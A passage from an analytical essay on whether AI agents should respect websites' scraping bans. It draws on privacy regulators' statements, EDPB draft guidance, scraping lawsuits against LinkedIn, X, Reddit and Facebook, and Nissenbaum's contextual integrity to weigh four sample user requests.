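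The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has argued that scraping is just automated browsing, since it records what a human visitor could have seen and written down. Solove and Hartzog answer that automation makes collection so easy that the difference in scale becomes a difference in kind. Clearview could never have built its database by hand. Their answer applies much more strongly to Clearview than to the woman checking on her date. She could open the man's profile herself in two minutes, so he loses very little obscurity if her agent does it for her.

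Another weakness is that even if posting publicly is not consent to scraping, it is not necessarily a refusal either. To count as refusing, members must have posted under a rule against automated access. Many members have never read the rule, and some posts are older than its current version, as on X, which tightened its terms in 2023. The rules also never excluded all automated access. LinkedIn lets search engines index public profiles, so a member who searches for her own name can see that some software has been reading her page.

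The second step therefore needs to be weaker. Members posted on a site that banned unapproved automated collection, and they could fairly rely on that ban even if they had never read the terms. In the same way, a tenant relies on the lock on the street door, though she may not have read the lease clause about it or even know the lock is there.

### The platform's duty to its members

In August 2023, twelve privacy regulators, including those of the UK, Canada, Australia and Mexico, issued a *Joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* and sent it to the owners of YouTube, TikTok, Facebook, LinkedIn, Weibo and X. They wrote that in most jurisdictions, companies that host publicly accessible personal data must by law protect it from unlawful scraping. In many countries, mass scraping can also be a data breach that the company must report.

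The regulators listed what a platform might do:

- put specific staff in charge of the problem
- limit how many profiles one account can visit in an hour or a day
- use CAPTCHAs and block the addresses that scrapers come from
- send cease-and-desist letters and demand that scrapers delete what they took
- go to court to enforce terms that prohibit scraping

Regulators thus expect a platform to enforce its scraping ban on its members' behalf. If the ban is how the platform meets a duty to them, an agent that gets round it also defeats a protection that the law intends for them, so the agent can't weigh the ban as if it were only a commercial preference.

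In October 2024, after talks with several of the companies, sixteen regulators issued a follow-up, the *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2024). They extended the expectation to small businesses, which would include whoever runs the patient's support forum. They also said that a platform's permission does not by itself make scraping lawful. The platform still needs a legal basis for allowing it, must be open about it, and must get people's consent where the law requires it.

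A platform can therefore refuse on its members' behalf more easily than it can agree for them. People usually apply the same rule to anyone who looks after another person's affairs. A hospital receptionist, for example, can decline to tell a caller which ward a patient is on without asking the patient first, but she cannot sell the caller a list of patients.

EPIC went further in its LinkedIn brief and said the company had a fiduciary relationship with its members, meaning it must act in their interest. It argued that the order to give hiQ access had undermined this relationship. EPIC later told the Supreme Court that the ruling "makes it impossible" for companies to protect personal data. Solove and Hartzog describe protection from scraping as part of data security. A company may vet the partners it shares data with and bind them by contract, but these precautions achieve little if scrapers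 can take the same data without a contract.

The duty has limits, though. The joint statements are regulators' readings of their own laws, and no American regulator signed either one, although most of the platforms are American. Solove and Hartzog believe the US Federal Trade Commission could punish companies for leaving members' data unguarded, but they doubt it has the political strength to do so. More importantly, the duty is to prevent unlawful scraping, while the bans cover nearly all scraping. A ban that also covers job advertisements and training videos cannot exist only to protect members. An agent that meets such a ban does not know whether the law requires the platform to block its visit.

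The regulators were also worried mainly about volume. They acknowledged in 2024 that no safeguard catches all scraping, because careful scraping in small amounts can look like ordinary use of the site. That concern barely applies to the woman's agent, which opens one profile.

Defenders of the ban can use this point to support it. The companies told the regulators that they struggle to tell scrapers from legitimate visitors. To the platform, a scraper that spreads its work across thousands of accounts looks like thousands of agents with small errands. If well-behaved agents stay out, the platform can treat automated visits as suspicious. But if they come in whenever their own errand seems harmless, scrapers become harder to detect, and members lose some protection even though no single errand hurt anyone. I expect this to matter more as agents become common.

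Platforms are also not very loyal to their members. Several told the regulators that they allow mass collection for their own or other companies' commercial benefit, and Solove and Hartzog accuse companies of using privacy as a pretext for fighting competitors. A platform's ban still gives members some protection against scrapers, but nobody should take the platform's word for what its members want.

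### The European draft

The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping come closest to official support for deferring to a ban. They cover only private scraping to train generative AI, and the EDPB has not extended them to one person's agent. Some parts of their reasoning fit that case better than others.

Paragraph 37 applies the principle of data minimisation, which allows an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs. Before it starts scraping, the organisation should exclude websites that "clearly oppose the scraping of their content" through technical measures. The examples are robots.txt, a similar file called ai.txt, checks on robots' identity, and CAPTCHAs. This is less strict than it sounds, because the EDPB's summary at the front of the draft lists the same step among measures that organisations "could" take. The EDPB also doesn't mention terms of service here, so a ban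 that appears only in those terms may not qualify.

In paragraph 45, the EDPB says that people who put their data on an open web page have not consented to somebody scraping it for a particular purpose, and that some don't even know their data is online. It adds that a missing robots.txt file is not consent either. This reasoning applies almost unchanged to a user's agent, because it depends on what the exposed people did, not on what the collector plans to do. An agent therefore cannot tell from the absence of a ban whether those people agree.

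European law allows an organisation to use personal data without consent if it needs the data for a legitimate interest and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest. That weighing takes into account what those people can reasonably expect, which is the subject of paragraph 64. The EDPB accepts that people who made their own data visible to everyone are more likely to expect others to use it. They are less likely to expect this if the site blocks robots, but only "if data subjects are aware" that it does.

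In Example 4, a person uploads data to an open platform that does not prohibit scraping and tells its members that it may happen. That person can reasonably expect AI developers to scrape the data. In Example 5, the platform uses robots.txt and CAPTCHAs and states on its site that it does not allow the use of members' data to develop AI. Its members cannot reasonably expect anyone to scrape their data for that purpose.

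In both examples, the platform has told its members what to expect. Much of the web falls between the two, with a ban in terms of service that few members have opened and a robots.txt file that most have never heard of. By the EDPB's reasoning, a ban like that does little to change what members expect. The draft therefore supports the second step of the argument only for sites that have explained their ban in a way members are likely to notice.

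The expectation in Example 5 is also specific to AI training. A man might be astonished to learn that a company had trained a model on his holiday photographs, but unsurprised that a woman he was about to meet had looked him up. It is harder to say whether he would be surprised that she had used software to do it, and little in the draft helps answer that.

One of the EDPB's suggested safeguards may be more useful for agents. The EDPB recommends leaving out data that people can see only after logging in, as well as openly available data if the people it describes could not reasonably know how accessible it is. An online directory where anyone can look up a name and address might be an example of such open data. For an agent that logs in with its user's password, leaving out the login-only data would rule out most of what a social network contains.

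The draft may still change. The consultation closed on 30 October 2026, and on 17 November the EDPB's consultation page still listed only the July version.

### The objection that members never chose the ban

While the consultation was open, Hinfey (2026), in *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, argued against using these signals as a guide to what people want. She is the chief legal officer of Zyte, which sells scraping tools, so she has a stake in how binding the signals become, but her argument still deserves an answer.

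She points out that robots.txt cannot distinguish personal data from a recipe, and that the platform writes the file and can change it overnight without asking the people whose data is on the page. A member who wants the whole world to see her post may find that the platform has applied a "no AI" rule to it, and treating that rule as her wish attributes to her a choice she didn't make.

Hinfey then uses paragraph 45 against the EDPB. She argues that if the absence of a file doesn't show that people consent, its presence can't show that they refuse, and is at most one factor among several.

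Hinfey's objection is partly unfair to the draft. Paragraph 37 does not depend on what the members want, and in paragraph 64 the EDPB treats the site's restrictions as one of several factors, much as she recommends. But her objection does count against the argument for deference as people usually make it, because someone other than the members refused, and the members may not know about it.

The best reply is to give up the claim that the ban expresses the members' wishes and say that the platform made it on their behalf. The hospital receptionist keeps a patient's ward secret without his telling her to, because she is responsible for the patients and can't ask each of them every time the phone rings. Patients who want visitors can ring their friends themselves. Hinfey's symmetry also fails here, because a caller doesn't gain permission to look through the files when the receptionist leaves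 her desk, yet her refusal still has meaning when she is there.

Wrongly deferring to a ban also usually does less harm than wrongly ignoring one. If an agent defers to a ban that the members wouldn't have minded it breaking, its user usually loses some time, because a ban on automation doesn't stop her from opening the page herself. If it ignores a ban that the members were relying on, they can't get the information back. This is a good reason to defer in doubtful cases, but there are exceptions. A blind user may depend on an agent to read pages to her, and deferring could then leave her without the information altogether.

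The reply limits the ban's authority. A receptionist deserves deference because she is looking after the patients. If the ban gets its authority in the same way, that authority depends on how much the platform cares for its members, and a platform that bans scrapers while selling the same profiles to advertisers has little of it. Even when a platform takes its duty seriously, its ban gives the agent a reason to hold back but doesn't prove that the people on the page object.

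### What the agent would do with the four requests

An agent that followed this position would decline to scrape the site in all four cases, though the refusal is much easier to defend in some than in others.

The recruiter's list is the easiest case. The joint statements were written to prevent this, and doing the work by hand would be slow enough to give the 5,000 members some real protection. If the platform sold the recruiter a licence, it would no longer be refusing, and an agent that had treated the ban as the members' own refusal would have to conclude that they had all changed their minds. On the better version of the argument, the platform's permission does not prove that the members agree, so the agent would still need some other reason to think the list was acceptable.

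In the support forum case, the agent would tell the patient that the site doesn't allow automated reading and suggest that she read the threads herself or ask whoever runs the forum for permission. At thirty seconds a post, reading 300 posts would take her two and a half hours, a lot to ask of someone who has just started a new drug and feels unwell. Many of the people who wrote those posts were presumably hoping to help somebody like her. But people may write less on a forum about illness if outside software can read it freely.

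The date check is the most awkward case for this position. The woman has a sensible reason to ask, wants very little and could lawfully look for herself. The agent would tell her to open the profile, and could then help her think through what she found. The man gains almost nothing, since she sees the same page anyway. The best defense of the position is that the delay is short, and that if an agent makes exceptions for sympathetic users, it will soon make them for people who have learned to imitate those users.

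The agent would also refuse to search a site that bans scraping for the anonymous critic, which is the right result for him. But it would refuse because of the site's rules on automation, when the danger is that an angry man will find out who the critic is. If the critic had written on a blog with no robots.txt file or terms of service, there would be no ban to defer to. The agent would know from paragraph 45 that the critic had not consented, but the position would give it no further reason to leave him alone.

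## The case that the ban mainly serves the platform

People who want an agent to discount scraping bans argue that large platforms are less convincing when they cite members' privacy, because they also sell access to the members' data, build products from it or train AI models on it. On this view, a ban reflects what the platform wants, and the agent should give it the same weight as any other company's commercial preference.

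### Privacy as a pretext

*Privacy Pretexts* (Van Loo, 2022) gave the argument its name. Van Loo, a law professor at Boston University, argues that institutions increasingly use data privacy against the individuals it is meant to protect from them. Amazon, Meta and Alphabet keep information from competitors in the name of privacy. Banks under investigation have cited their customers' privacy to justify withholding files from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that protects those customers.

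Van Loo mainly worries that people lose their "data allies", his term for the digital helpers, competitors and regulators that need personal data to act in people's interests. An app that logs in to a woman's bank account to check whether she is overpaying would be a data ally, and an AI agent could be one too.

*Digital Gatekeepers* (Kadri, 2021) makes a related argument about the law behind the bans. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US federal law, makes it illegal to access a website "without authorization" and obtain information from it. Some courts have read this to mean that a platform can decide who may enter its website, much as a landowner can with a field, even if the site is open to everyone else. Kadri says that platforms anxious about profits and reputation have used this power to "scare and sue" academics, journalists, businesses and consumers. He compares relying on platforms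 to protect the public with letting foxes guard a henhouse. The bans restrict outsiders but leave the platform free to use the same data.

Nobody can observe a company's motive directly, so the argument compares what a platform forbids scrapers to do with what it lets its own products or paying customers do. If it lets them do the same thing, privacy cannot be its only reason for the ban. Privacy may still be part of the reason, and Van Loo accepts that there is usually "an element of truth" in such privacy claims. Four disputes show how large that element can be.

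### LinkedIn and the restless employee

LinkedIn had a reasonable privacy complaint about hiQ, which scraped public profiles and used them to sell employers two products. Keeper predicted which employees were most at risk of being recruited away, and Skill Mapper summarised the skills of a whole workforce. An employer who saw from Keeper that a valued engineer might leave could offer her a bonus to stay, or could quietly pass her over for promotion on the assumption that she was leaving anyway.

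LinkedIn told hiQ to stop scraping its site in May 2017, and hiQ went to court to keep its access. LinkedIn's best evidence was a setting called Do Not Broadcast, which lets members change their profiles without notifying their connections. More than 50 million members had used it. LinkedIn argued that members preparing to look for a new job didn't want their employers to know, and that hiQ's software would expose them.

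The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, was not persuaded. Judge Berzon found no evidence that most people used the setting to hide a job search, since many may just not have wanted to pester their contacts. Employers could also still read the new information on the profile, which fit her view that public profiles are meant to be seen.

LinkedIn's own products also counted against it. Customers of its Recruiter service could follow a member without her knowledge and receive an alert when she changed her profile. They could also export names, employers and job titles from public profiles. In 2017 LinkedIn's chief executive talked about using members' data to tell employers what skills they would need, and the company later launched Talent Insights, which did something similar to hiQ's Skill Mapper. LinkedIn staff had attended hiQ's conferences since 2015, so the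 company knew about hiQ well before it objected.

This is good evidence of a mixed motive, but the court's treatment of Do Not Broadcast is less decisive than it sounds. If only one in ten of the people who used the setting were hiding a job search, five million people would still have had reason to fear Keeper. The court was also deciding only whether hiQ could keep its access while the case continued, so it weighed the likely collapse of hiQ's business against limited evidence on privacy. It reached the same result in April 2022, after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider.

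LinkedIn eventually won without the privacy argument. In November 2022, the trial judge, Edward Chen, ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's User Agreement by scraping the site and by using contractors who set up fake accounts. The companies settled the next month. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn, and it had to destroy the profile data it had collected. The settlement also gave any member who had been afraid of Keeper the result she wanted.

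### X's subscription service

X's commercial motive was easier to establish because X described it in its court papers. In July 2023, the company sued Bright Data, an Israeli firm that sells scraped data and the tools for collecting it. X banned scraping but sold access to the same posts through an API with several subscription tiers.

In May 2024, Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*. His order opens with a warning from the hiQ litigation that letting platforms decide who may use public data "risks the possible creation of information monopolies". Alsup then reasoned that X had no right to stop others from copying its members' posts, because the members own what they post and give X only a non-exclusive licence to use it.

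X was trying to get that right through its terms of service instead. Alsup noted that X could have asked members to hand over ownership of their posts, but it might then have lost the legal protections platforms have for content that belongs to others. He concluded that X was building a private copyright system, which the federal Copyright Act does not allow.

Copyright law does not exist to protect privacy, so Alsup wrote that a platform's claim to protect its users' privacy should survive where X's claims had failed. But he found that X "is not looking to protect X users' privacy". It had complained that scraping interfered with its sale of data, and it was content for others to copy its users' posts "so long as it gets paid".

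X changed lawyers and tried again. In November, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), Alsup's second order in the case, revived part of it, letting X go ahead with its claims about improper access to its servers. X now had detailed allegations about those servers. It said that scrapers made up only 3 to 5% of its traffic but sent as many as 99% of the requests to some parts of the site, and that it was spending more than $100 million a year on extra capacity as a result.

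X had also added allegations that members were unlikely to know Bright Data had copied their posts, that X's privacy policies no longer protected the copies, and that X could not make sure anyone deleted them. Alsup replied that these might be reasons to bring a privacy case, but X had not brought one. The claims about copying and selling data stayed barred.

Those rulings are weaker evidence about X's sincerity than they appear. Alsup was reading a complaint and had heard no witnesses on why X banned scraping. Companies also have to tell courts how they themselves were harmed. When X argued in the second round that Bright Data was competing unfairly by violating privacy laws, Alsup objected that X had not explained what entitled it to sue over injuries to consumers. So a platform that cared deeply about its members might still fill its complaint with server bills and lost subscriptions,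 because it can claim for those losses.

X's treatment of the data outside court is more telling. Calcalist's *Bright Data countersues Musk's X, accusing it of monopolizing public data access* reports that Bright Data, in its reply and counterclaim, accused X of selling information that members considered private and of stopping them from opting out of its use in X's chatbots. Bright Data also alleged that xAI, X's sister company, approached it in May 2024 for help scraping other websites, some with terms much like X's. These are a rival's accusations, and Bright Data defends its own scraping with the argument Clearview made about faces, saying it threatens nobody's privacy because it "only scrapes public information".

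Alsup let most of Bright Data's antitrust claims proceed in April 2025. MLex's *X Corp. must face US antitrust claims in data-scraping case, judge rules* (2025) reports that he thought X's terms could plausibly stop its data customers from ever buying from a company that scrapes X. According to Law360's *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*., the companies said two months later that they had settled in principle, and the judge put the case on hold. No trial had tested either side's account of the other's motives.

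### Reddit and the posts people delete

Reddit's privacy claim is more specific than X's. People use Reddit to ask about divorces, addictions and rashes, often under a made-up name, and sometimes they delete what they wrote. Reddit says scrapers keep the deleted posts.

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025. It alleged that Anthropic had trained its Claude models on Reddit posts without permission, and that Anthropic's bots had visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. According to Reddit, companies that license its data receive an automatic notice when a member deletes a post and must then delete their own copy. Anthropic had no licence, so it received no notices. Anthropic disputes Reddit's claims.

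Reddit gave a similar reason in August 2025 when it restricted the Internet Archive, a non-profit library whose Wayback Machine keeps copies of old web pages. It told The Verge that AI companies had been scraping Reddit posts from the archived copies, and complained that the Archive did not remove posts that members had deleted. Reddit limited the Wayback Machine to its home page, which lists the day's popular posts but not the discussions underneath.

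There is plenty of evidence that Reddit also had a commercial motive. In April 2023, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told the New York Times that the company's data was very valuable and that it didn't need to give that value to the world's largest companies for free. Reddit licensed its posts to Google in early 2024, reportedly for about $60 million a year, and to OpenAI a few months later. Before going public, it told investors that it had signed data licences worth $203 million in total. The people who wrote the posts had agreed to this only by accepting Reddit's terms. Unlicensed scrapers and free archives make it harder to charge for those posts, so Reddit would have had reason to act against them even if nobody had ever deleted anything.

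Anthropic moved Reddit's case against it to federal court, arguing that the claims were really about copyright, and Reddit asked to have the case sent back. Whether the claims are about copyright is similar to the question Alsup faced with X, but the answer doesn't depend on whether Reddit is sincere about deleted posts. In October 2025, Reddit also sued three data companies and the AI search company Perplexity. It accused the data companies of collecting its posts from Google's search results, and Perplexity of using the data.

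Reddit's argument is stronger than X's because the licence is supposed to protect people who delete their posts. Suppose a man describes his drinking on Reddit and takes the post down a year later, when he is applying for jobs. A licensed company has to delete its copy, while a scraper can keep one indefinitely. The difference is smaller for AI training, because deleting a post from a dataset does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it.

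### Facebook and the advertising researchers

The dispute closest to an agent's situation involved software that people had chosen to install. Researchers at New York University studied political advertising on Facebook through a project called Ad Observatory. They wanted to know who was paying to influence which voters, so they asked volunteers to add an extension called Ad Observer to their browsers. The extension copied the ads each volunteer saw on Facebook, along with Facebook's explanation of why it had shown them to her.

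In October 2020, Facebook told the extension's developers to stop collecting data and threatened "enforcement action". It disabled their accounts in August 2021. Facebook said the extension had collected data about users who had neither installed it nor agreed to the collection, and that it had acted in line with its privacy programme under an order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. That order came from the settlement after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which Facebook itself had given outsiders access to members' data.

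Tech Policy Press' *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* points out that these other users were advertisers, whose advertisements were already public and whom Facebook listed in its own archive. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about the volunteers' friends. The digital rights group EFF (2021) called Facebook's explanation "privacywashing".

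Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, then publicly corrected Facebook in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg two days after the accounts were disabled. He said the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. He added that Facebook had promised to tell the agency before it invoked the order in public and had not done so. He hoped the company was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims". Facebook acknowledged that the order had not required it to cut the researchers off, but it did not reverse the decision.

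This is the clearest pretext of the four cases. Facebook said it was protecting the privacy of advertisers, who had paid it to show their messages to strangers. It cited a regulator's order, but the regulator said publicly that the order did not require what Facebook had done. The researchers were also studying something that could embarrass the company.

X also sued a critic, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had used scraped tweets in reports about hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, saying it was about punishing the group for its speech. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* that appeal judges also seemed sceptical of X's claims at a hearing in September 2026.

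European law gives some researchers a right to publicly available data from the largest platforms. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the European Commission found X accepted only 4.7% of the requests it received. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give one research group access before the Hungarian elections. If an agent had treated X's refusals as refusals by X's members, it would have helped the company avoid scrutiny that some members probably wanted.

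### When a self-interested ban still protects people

Defenders of scraping bans can argue that a ban meant to protect a platform's revenue may also protect its members, just as a shopkeeper's lock protects both his stock and the family in the flat upstairs. If the ban keeps a stalker or a data broker away from members, they benefit whatever the company's motive.

According to Law360's *LinkedIn Secures Ban On Sweeping Data Scraping Operations*, a California judge finalised an agreement that permanently bars two software companies from LinkedIn and requires them to destroy any profiles they took. LinkedIn had accused them of "industrial-scale" scraping of millions of profiles. LinkedIn sells access to professional data, so it had a strong commercial reason to stop them. Still, the members whose profiles the companies took are better off if the copies are gone.

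Making the market for personal data more competitive could also leave people worse off. Bamberger and Corren (2026) argue that most competition arguments fit poorly with privacy, and that promoting competition sometimes directly reduces privacy. If ten companies hold copies of a woman's work history, they may offer employers a better price than LinkedIn does, but she would have to ask each of them for a correction, and any of their databases might leak. Van Loo's argument works best when a new competitor serves the people in the data, whereas hiQ served their employers.

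Courts have sometimes accepted a privacy justification from a company that was also protecting its profits. When Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, challenged Apple's App Store rules, Apple defended them partly by showing that they improved users' privacy and security. Douglas, in *Data Privacy Protection as a Procompetitive Justification*, argues that antitrust law should accept such a defence only if the restriction also helps competition. That limit is sensible for a court deciding an antitrust case, but an agent faces the simpler question of whether the restriction makes people safer.

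The reply succeeds when the ban actually changes what happens to people's data. Reddit's deletion notices could do that if its licensees act on them and Reddit checks that they do. X also requires developers to remove deleted posts, so its point about lost control had some substance, even though Alsup had good reason to think X mainly wanted money. The reply fails for the researchers Facebook kept out, because excluding them protected only advertisers who had already published their ads. It also fails if paying customers can do everything a scraper does, with no further duties to the people in the data.

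How long the agent or its user keeps the data also matters. Deletion duties protect people from copies that remain after the original is removed. The woman who checks her date's profile on Thursday and keeps no copy has nothing to delete. But the recruiter keeps a spreadsheet, so a member who removes her phone number from her profile next month might still get calls from people who have the old list. A licence that required the recruiter to refresh the list would help her, but she would not have that protection if an agent scraped the list for him.

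### The claim that remains

An agent that concludes a platform's privacy reason is a pretext has learned that the company is a poor representative of the people on its pages. It still doesn't know whether those people mind being looked up or would be hurt by it. If a medical receptionist turns out to be selling patient lists, the patients have even more reason to worry about who gets their details.

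The critics of the platforms mostly recognise this. Kadri wants Congress to stop platforms from using trespass law to close public websites, but he also wants it to pass specific laws on how people may collect and use the information on them. He says these laws would fill a gap that decisions like hiQ created. Alsup left room for genuine privacy claims in both of his orders. These critics object to a company making these decisions alone, but they don't conclude that nobody should make them.

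Van Loo's idea of a data ally is also easy to stretch too far. The budgeting app looks at the account of the woman who installed it, and Ad Observer copied advertisements that Facebook had shown to the project's volunteers. In both cases, the person the software might expose was the one who asked for its help. If a user asks her agent to download her own posts from a network that bans automation, the pretext argument is very strong, because the company would be citing her privacy to keep her from her own writing. In each of the four requests, the agent is still the user's ally, but most of the personal data belongs to other people.

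If a platform bans scraping to make money, it probably licenses its data for the same reason. An agent that ignores the ban because of that motive has no good reason to take a licence as reassurance about the site's users.

All four disputes involved very large companies, most with a data business to protect. Martin (2023) argues in *Platforms, Privacy, and the Honeypot Problem* that platforms without competition may abuse their market power through their governance policies. A gardening forum with 900 members has no such power. If its owner says she bans bots because members post pictures of their homes, an agent has little reason to doubt her.

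### Where this leaves the four requests

An agent that took this position would give the ban weight roughly in proportion to how much each request would cost the platform.

The date check costs the platform almost nothing. The agent opens a page or two, and the woman was never going to buy a data subscription to find out whether a man really is a dentist. The agent would go ahead, which is better than making her open the same page by hand. If the profile is visible without logging in, she may not be breaking a promise, depending on the terms. MediaPost's *X Corp. Can Revive Scraping Battle With Bright Data, Judge Rules* reports that in a separate case, brought by Meta, Judge Chen ruled that Bright Data had not violated Meta's terms by collecting public data while logged out. If the agent has to use her account, it should warn her that the platform could suspend it.

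The argument fits the patient's support forum badly. The agent can reasonably doubt that the ban on bots is meant to protect members' privacy if the forum sells their posts to drug companies. But if a volunteer runs the forum and pays for the server herself, she has no commercial motive for the ban, and the agent no longer has that reason to discount it. Most people who hold this position would probably still let the agent read 300 posts slowly, which wouldn't strain the server. They would need a further argument for why the members' own feelings about this don't matter.

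The anonymous critic fares worst if the agent treats the ban as protecting only the platform's interests. Comparing his posts with other people's writing uses some page views and loses the platform no sales, so the ban would give him almost no protection, and the agent would help the man find him. The critic could lose his job even if the platform banned scraping purely to sell its data.

The recruiter's list is the only request that seriously competes with something a platform sells, so the position gives the ban the most weight here. The agent might refuse because the recruiter would be taking for free what LinkedIn charges for, or because he had accepted terms that forbid it. Both objections would disappear if he bought a subscription that covered the list, though the 5,000 members would still have had no say.

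## The case for weighing the exposed people's interests directly

Supporters of the third position argue that an agent owes consideration directly to the exposed people, whatever the company hosting their pages has forbidden. They treat a scraping ban as evidence about what those people want and what might hurt them, but give it no authority of its own. A note on a front door asking visitors not to ring because a baby is asleep works in much the same way. A visitor keeps quiet for the baby's sake, so he should also keep quiet if there is no note but he can see the cot through the window, and he can ring if the note is years out of date.

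On this view, the agent may sometimes go ahead despite a ban, if the visit would do the people on the page no real harm. It must also sometimes decline when there is no ban. The second consequence is more demanding, and neither of the other positions leads to it, since both start from what the platform has forbidden.

The platform's server bills and the promise a user made when she opened her account still count, but as the company's own complaints. It matters much less whether the company's privacy reason is a pretext, because the people on the page are just as exposed either way.

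### What an assistant owes to strangers

Iason Gabriel and colleagues give a philosophical basis for this view in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report from Google DeepMind. They describe alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act on the right values, as a relationship between four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. It might favour its developer over its user, for example by nudging her to spend more time with it than is good for her. It might favour its user over society, so an agent that does exactly what its user asked can still be misaligned.

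The word "disproportionately" matters because nearly everything an assistant does for one person puts someone else at a small disadvantage. If it improves a woman's job application, the other applicants' chances fall slightly, and nobody thinks it has wronged them. Unmasking the critic is different because the user gets what he wants only by taking away the anonymity the critic was relying on.

This account explains why an agent can owe something to people who can't instruct it, but not how much. "Society" is also a very large party, and since the person exposed is often a single person with a profile page, a theory of privacy is more useful at that scale.

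### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out such a theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and developed it in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). She argues that privacy is contextual integrity, meaning that information flows according to the norms of the setting where people shared it, rather than secrecy or control over information. People routinely share personal details, and they feel wronged when the details travel in a way that breaks those norms. A patient expects her doctor to discuss her test results with a specialist but not with her employer. Nissenbaum also rejects the idea that public information is free for any use, because public places have norms too.

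In the book, she describes a flow of information with five parameters:

- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender, who passes it on
- the recipient, who gets it
- the information type, such as a diagnosis or a salary
- the transmission principle, the condition on which it passes from one to the other

The transmission principle is the least familiar of these. Examples include confidentiality, reciprocity, need and legal compulsion. A man may tell a friend about his debts in confidence, and tell a court about the same debts because it has ordered him to. The friend must not repeat what he hears, but the court may put it on record.

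Nissenbaum's test has two stages. The first is to compare a new practice with the established norms. If any parameter has changed, the practice is suspect. The second is to judge whether it can be justified anyway, given the interests of everyone affected, broader values such as freedom and fairness, and the purpose of the setting. The test somewhat favors existing practices, but a new one can still pass.

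Here is how the five parameters apply to the support forum and the anonymous critic.

| Parameter | Forum posts, as written | The patient's summary | The critic's posts, as written | The name the man wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The member, or her child or husband | The same people, as a group | The man he criticises | The critic |
| Sender | The member | The members, through the agent | The critic | Nobody; the agent works it out |
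| Recipient | Other patients and anyone who finds the thread | One new patient, and the company running her agent | The public | The man he criticised |
| Information type | Symptoms, doses, diagnoses | How many people report each side effect | An opinion | A name, perhaps an employer |
| Transmission principle | Mutual help | Mutual help | Anonymity | None that the critic accepted |

#### The support forum

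Very little changes in the patient's case, because she is the kind of reader the members had in mind and she wants the information for the reason they shared it. The summary also reveals less about each member than their own posts do.

The company whose computers run the agent may also be a recipient, though, because it may keep a record. OpenAI (2025), in a statement on consumer privacy, tells ChatGPT users that they can opt out of having their conversations used for training. If the pages an agent reads count as part of the conversation, a stranger's post about her illness could become training material, and only the patient using the agent could opt out. The agent can't change its developer's policy, but it can avoid copying whole posts into its notes.

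When a mother writes about her son's reaction to the drug, his interests matter too, because she chose to share it and he didn't. He is safe enough if the summary reports only that three parents mentioned nightmares, but much less safe if it repeats that a boy in a named town had a seizure at his school concert.

A ban can be useful evidence about the transmission principle. If the forum's owner has pinned a notice saying that members write on the understanding that no outside software reads their posts, she is describing a norm of the forum, and the agent should believe her. A standard clause on automated access, copied from another site's terms, is much weaker evidence.

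With that exception, the summary passes the first stage as long as it names nobody and quotes nothing distinctive. Even if using software counts as a departure from the norm, the second stage still favours the patient. The forum exists so that people taking a drug can learn from each other, and a tired patient who can't read 300 posts needs help to do that.

#### The anonymous critic

In the critic's case, every parameter changes. He gave the public his opinion of the man but withheld his own name. The man wants that name, which nobody has disclosed. The agent would have to infer it by combining remarks the critic made to other audiences, such as a mention of his town in a question about bicycle repairs, and the recipient would be the person he was hiding from.

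The request clearly fails the first stage. At the second, the man's best argument is that the critic may have defamed him, and people shouldn't be able to ruin somebody's reputation under a made-up name. That interest is serious, but in many countries he can ask a court to order the platform to disclose who runs the account. A judge can consider whether the post is plausibly defamatory before anyone learns the name, and the platform's records identify the right person more reliably than a resemblance in writing style. The law already provides a transmission principle for this information, and the agent would be helping the man avoid it.

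Public criticism also depends on some people being able to speak anonymously. An employee who reports unsafe practices at her workplace may not be able to risk using her name. The second stage therefore strengthens the case against the request, and the answer is the same whether the critic wrote on a network with a strict scraping ban or on a blog with no rules.

#### Where the norms are unsettled

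The theory gives a less clear answer about the date check. People commonly look each other up before a first date, so the man can hardly be surprised if the woman reads his profile, but no settled norm yet covers sending software to do it. If the agent opens one page and reports whether the job and the photographs match, using it is much like reading the profile herself. It becomes more like hiring an investigator if the agent goes on to look up his past addresses and his sister's divorce.

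To choose between these descriptions, someone applying contextual integrity must judge what the agent actually does. Critics can fairly object that the theory doesn't settle this, but it does help identify the details that matter, none of which appear in a robots.txt file.

### What AI developers tell their models

Some of what AI developers have published about how they want their models to behave comes close to this position. In Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to use good judgment about "the interests and wellbeing of any non-principals where relevant". Anthropic also wants Claude to treat text on a web page as information, so a ban is something for Claude to weigh, as it is under the third position.

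This guidance does not fit the exposed people well, because Anthropic mostly explains non-principals with examples of people who take part in the conversation, such as the other side in a negotiation. The man on the profile page takes no part in the conversation and will never hear of it. The passages on harm cover him better. In them, Anthropic compares the model to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others", and it names searching the web among the actions that should not be harmful.

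Anthropic lists "Individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance" among the values the model should weigh, and the same list includes "Education and the right to access information". It says the list is in no particular order. To judge how much a possible harm matters, the model should consider, among other things:

- how likely the harm is
- whether the information is freely available anyway
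- how severe and reversible the harm is
- how many people it affects
- whether anyone consented

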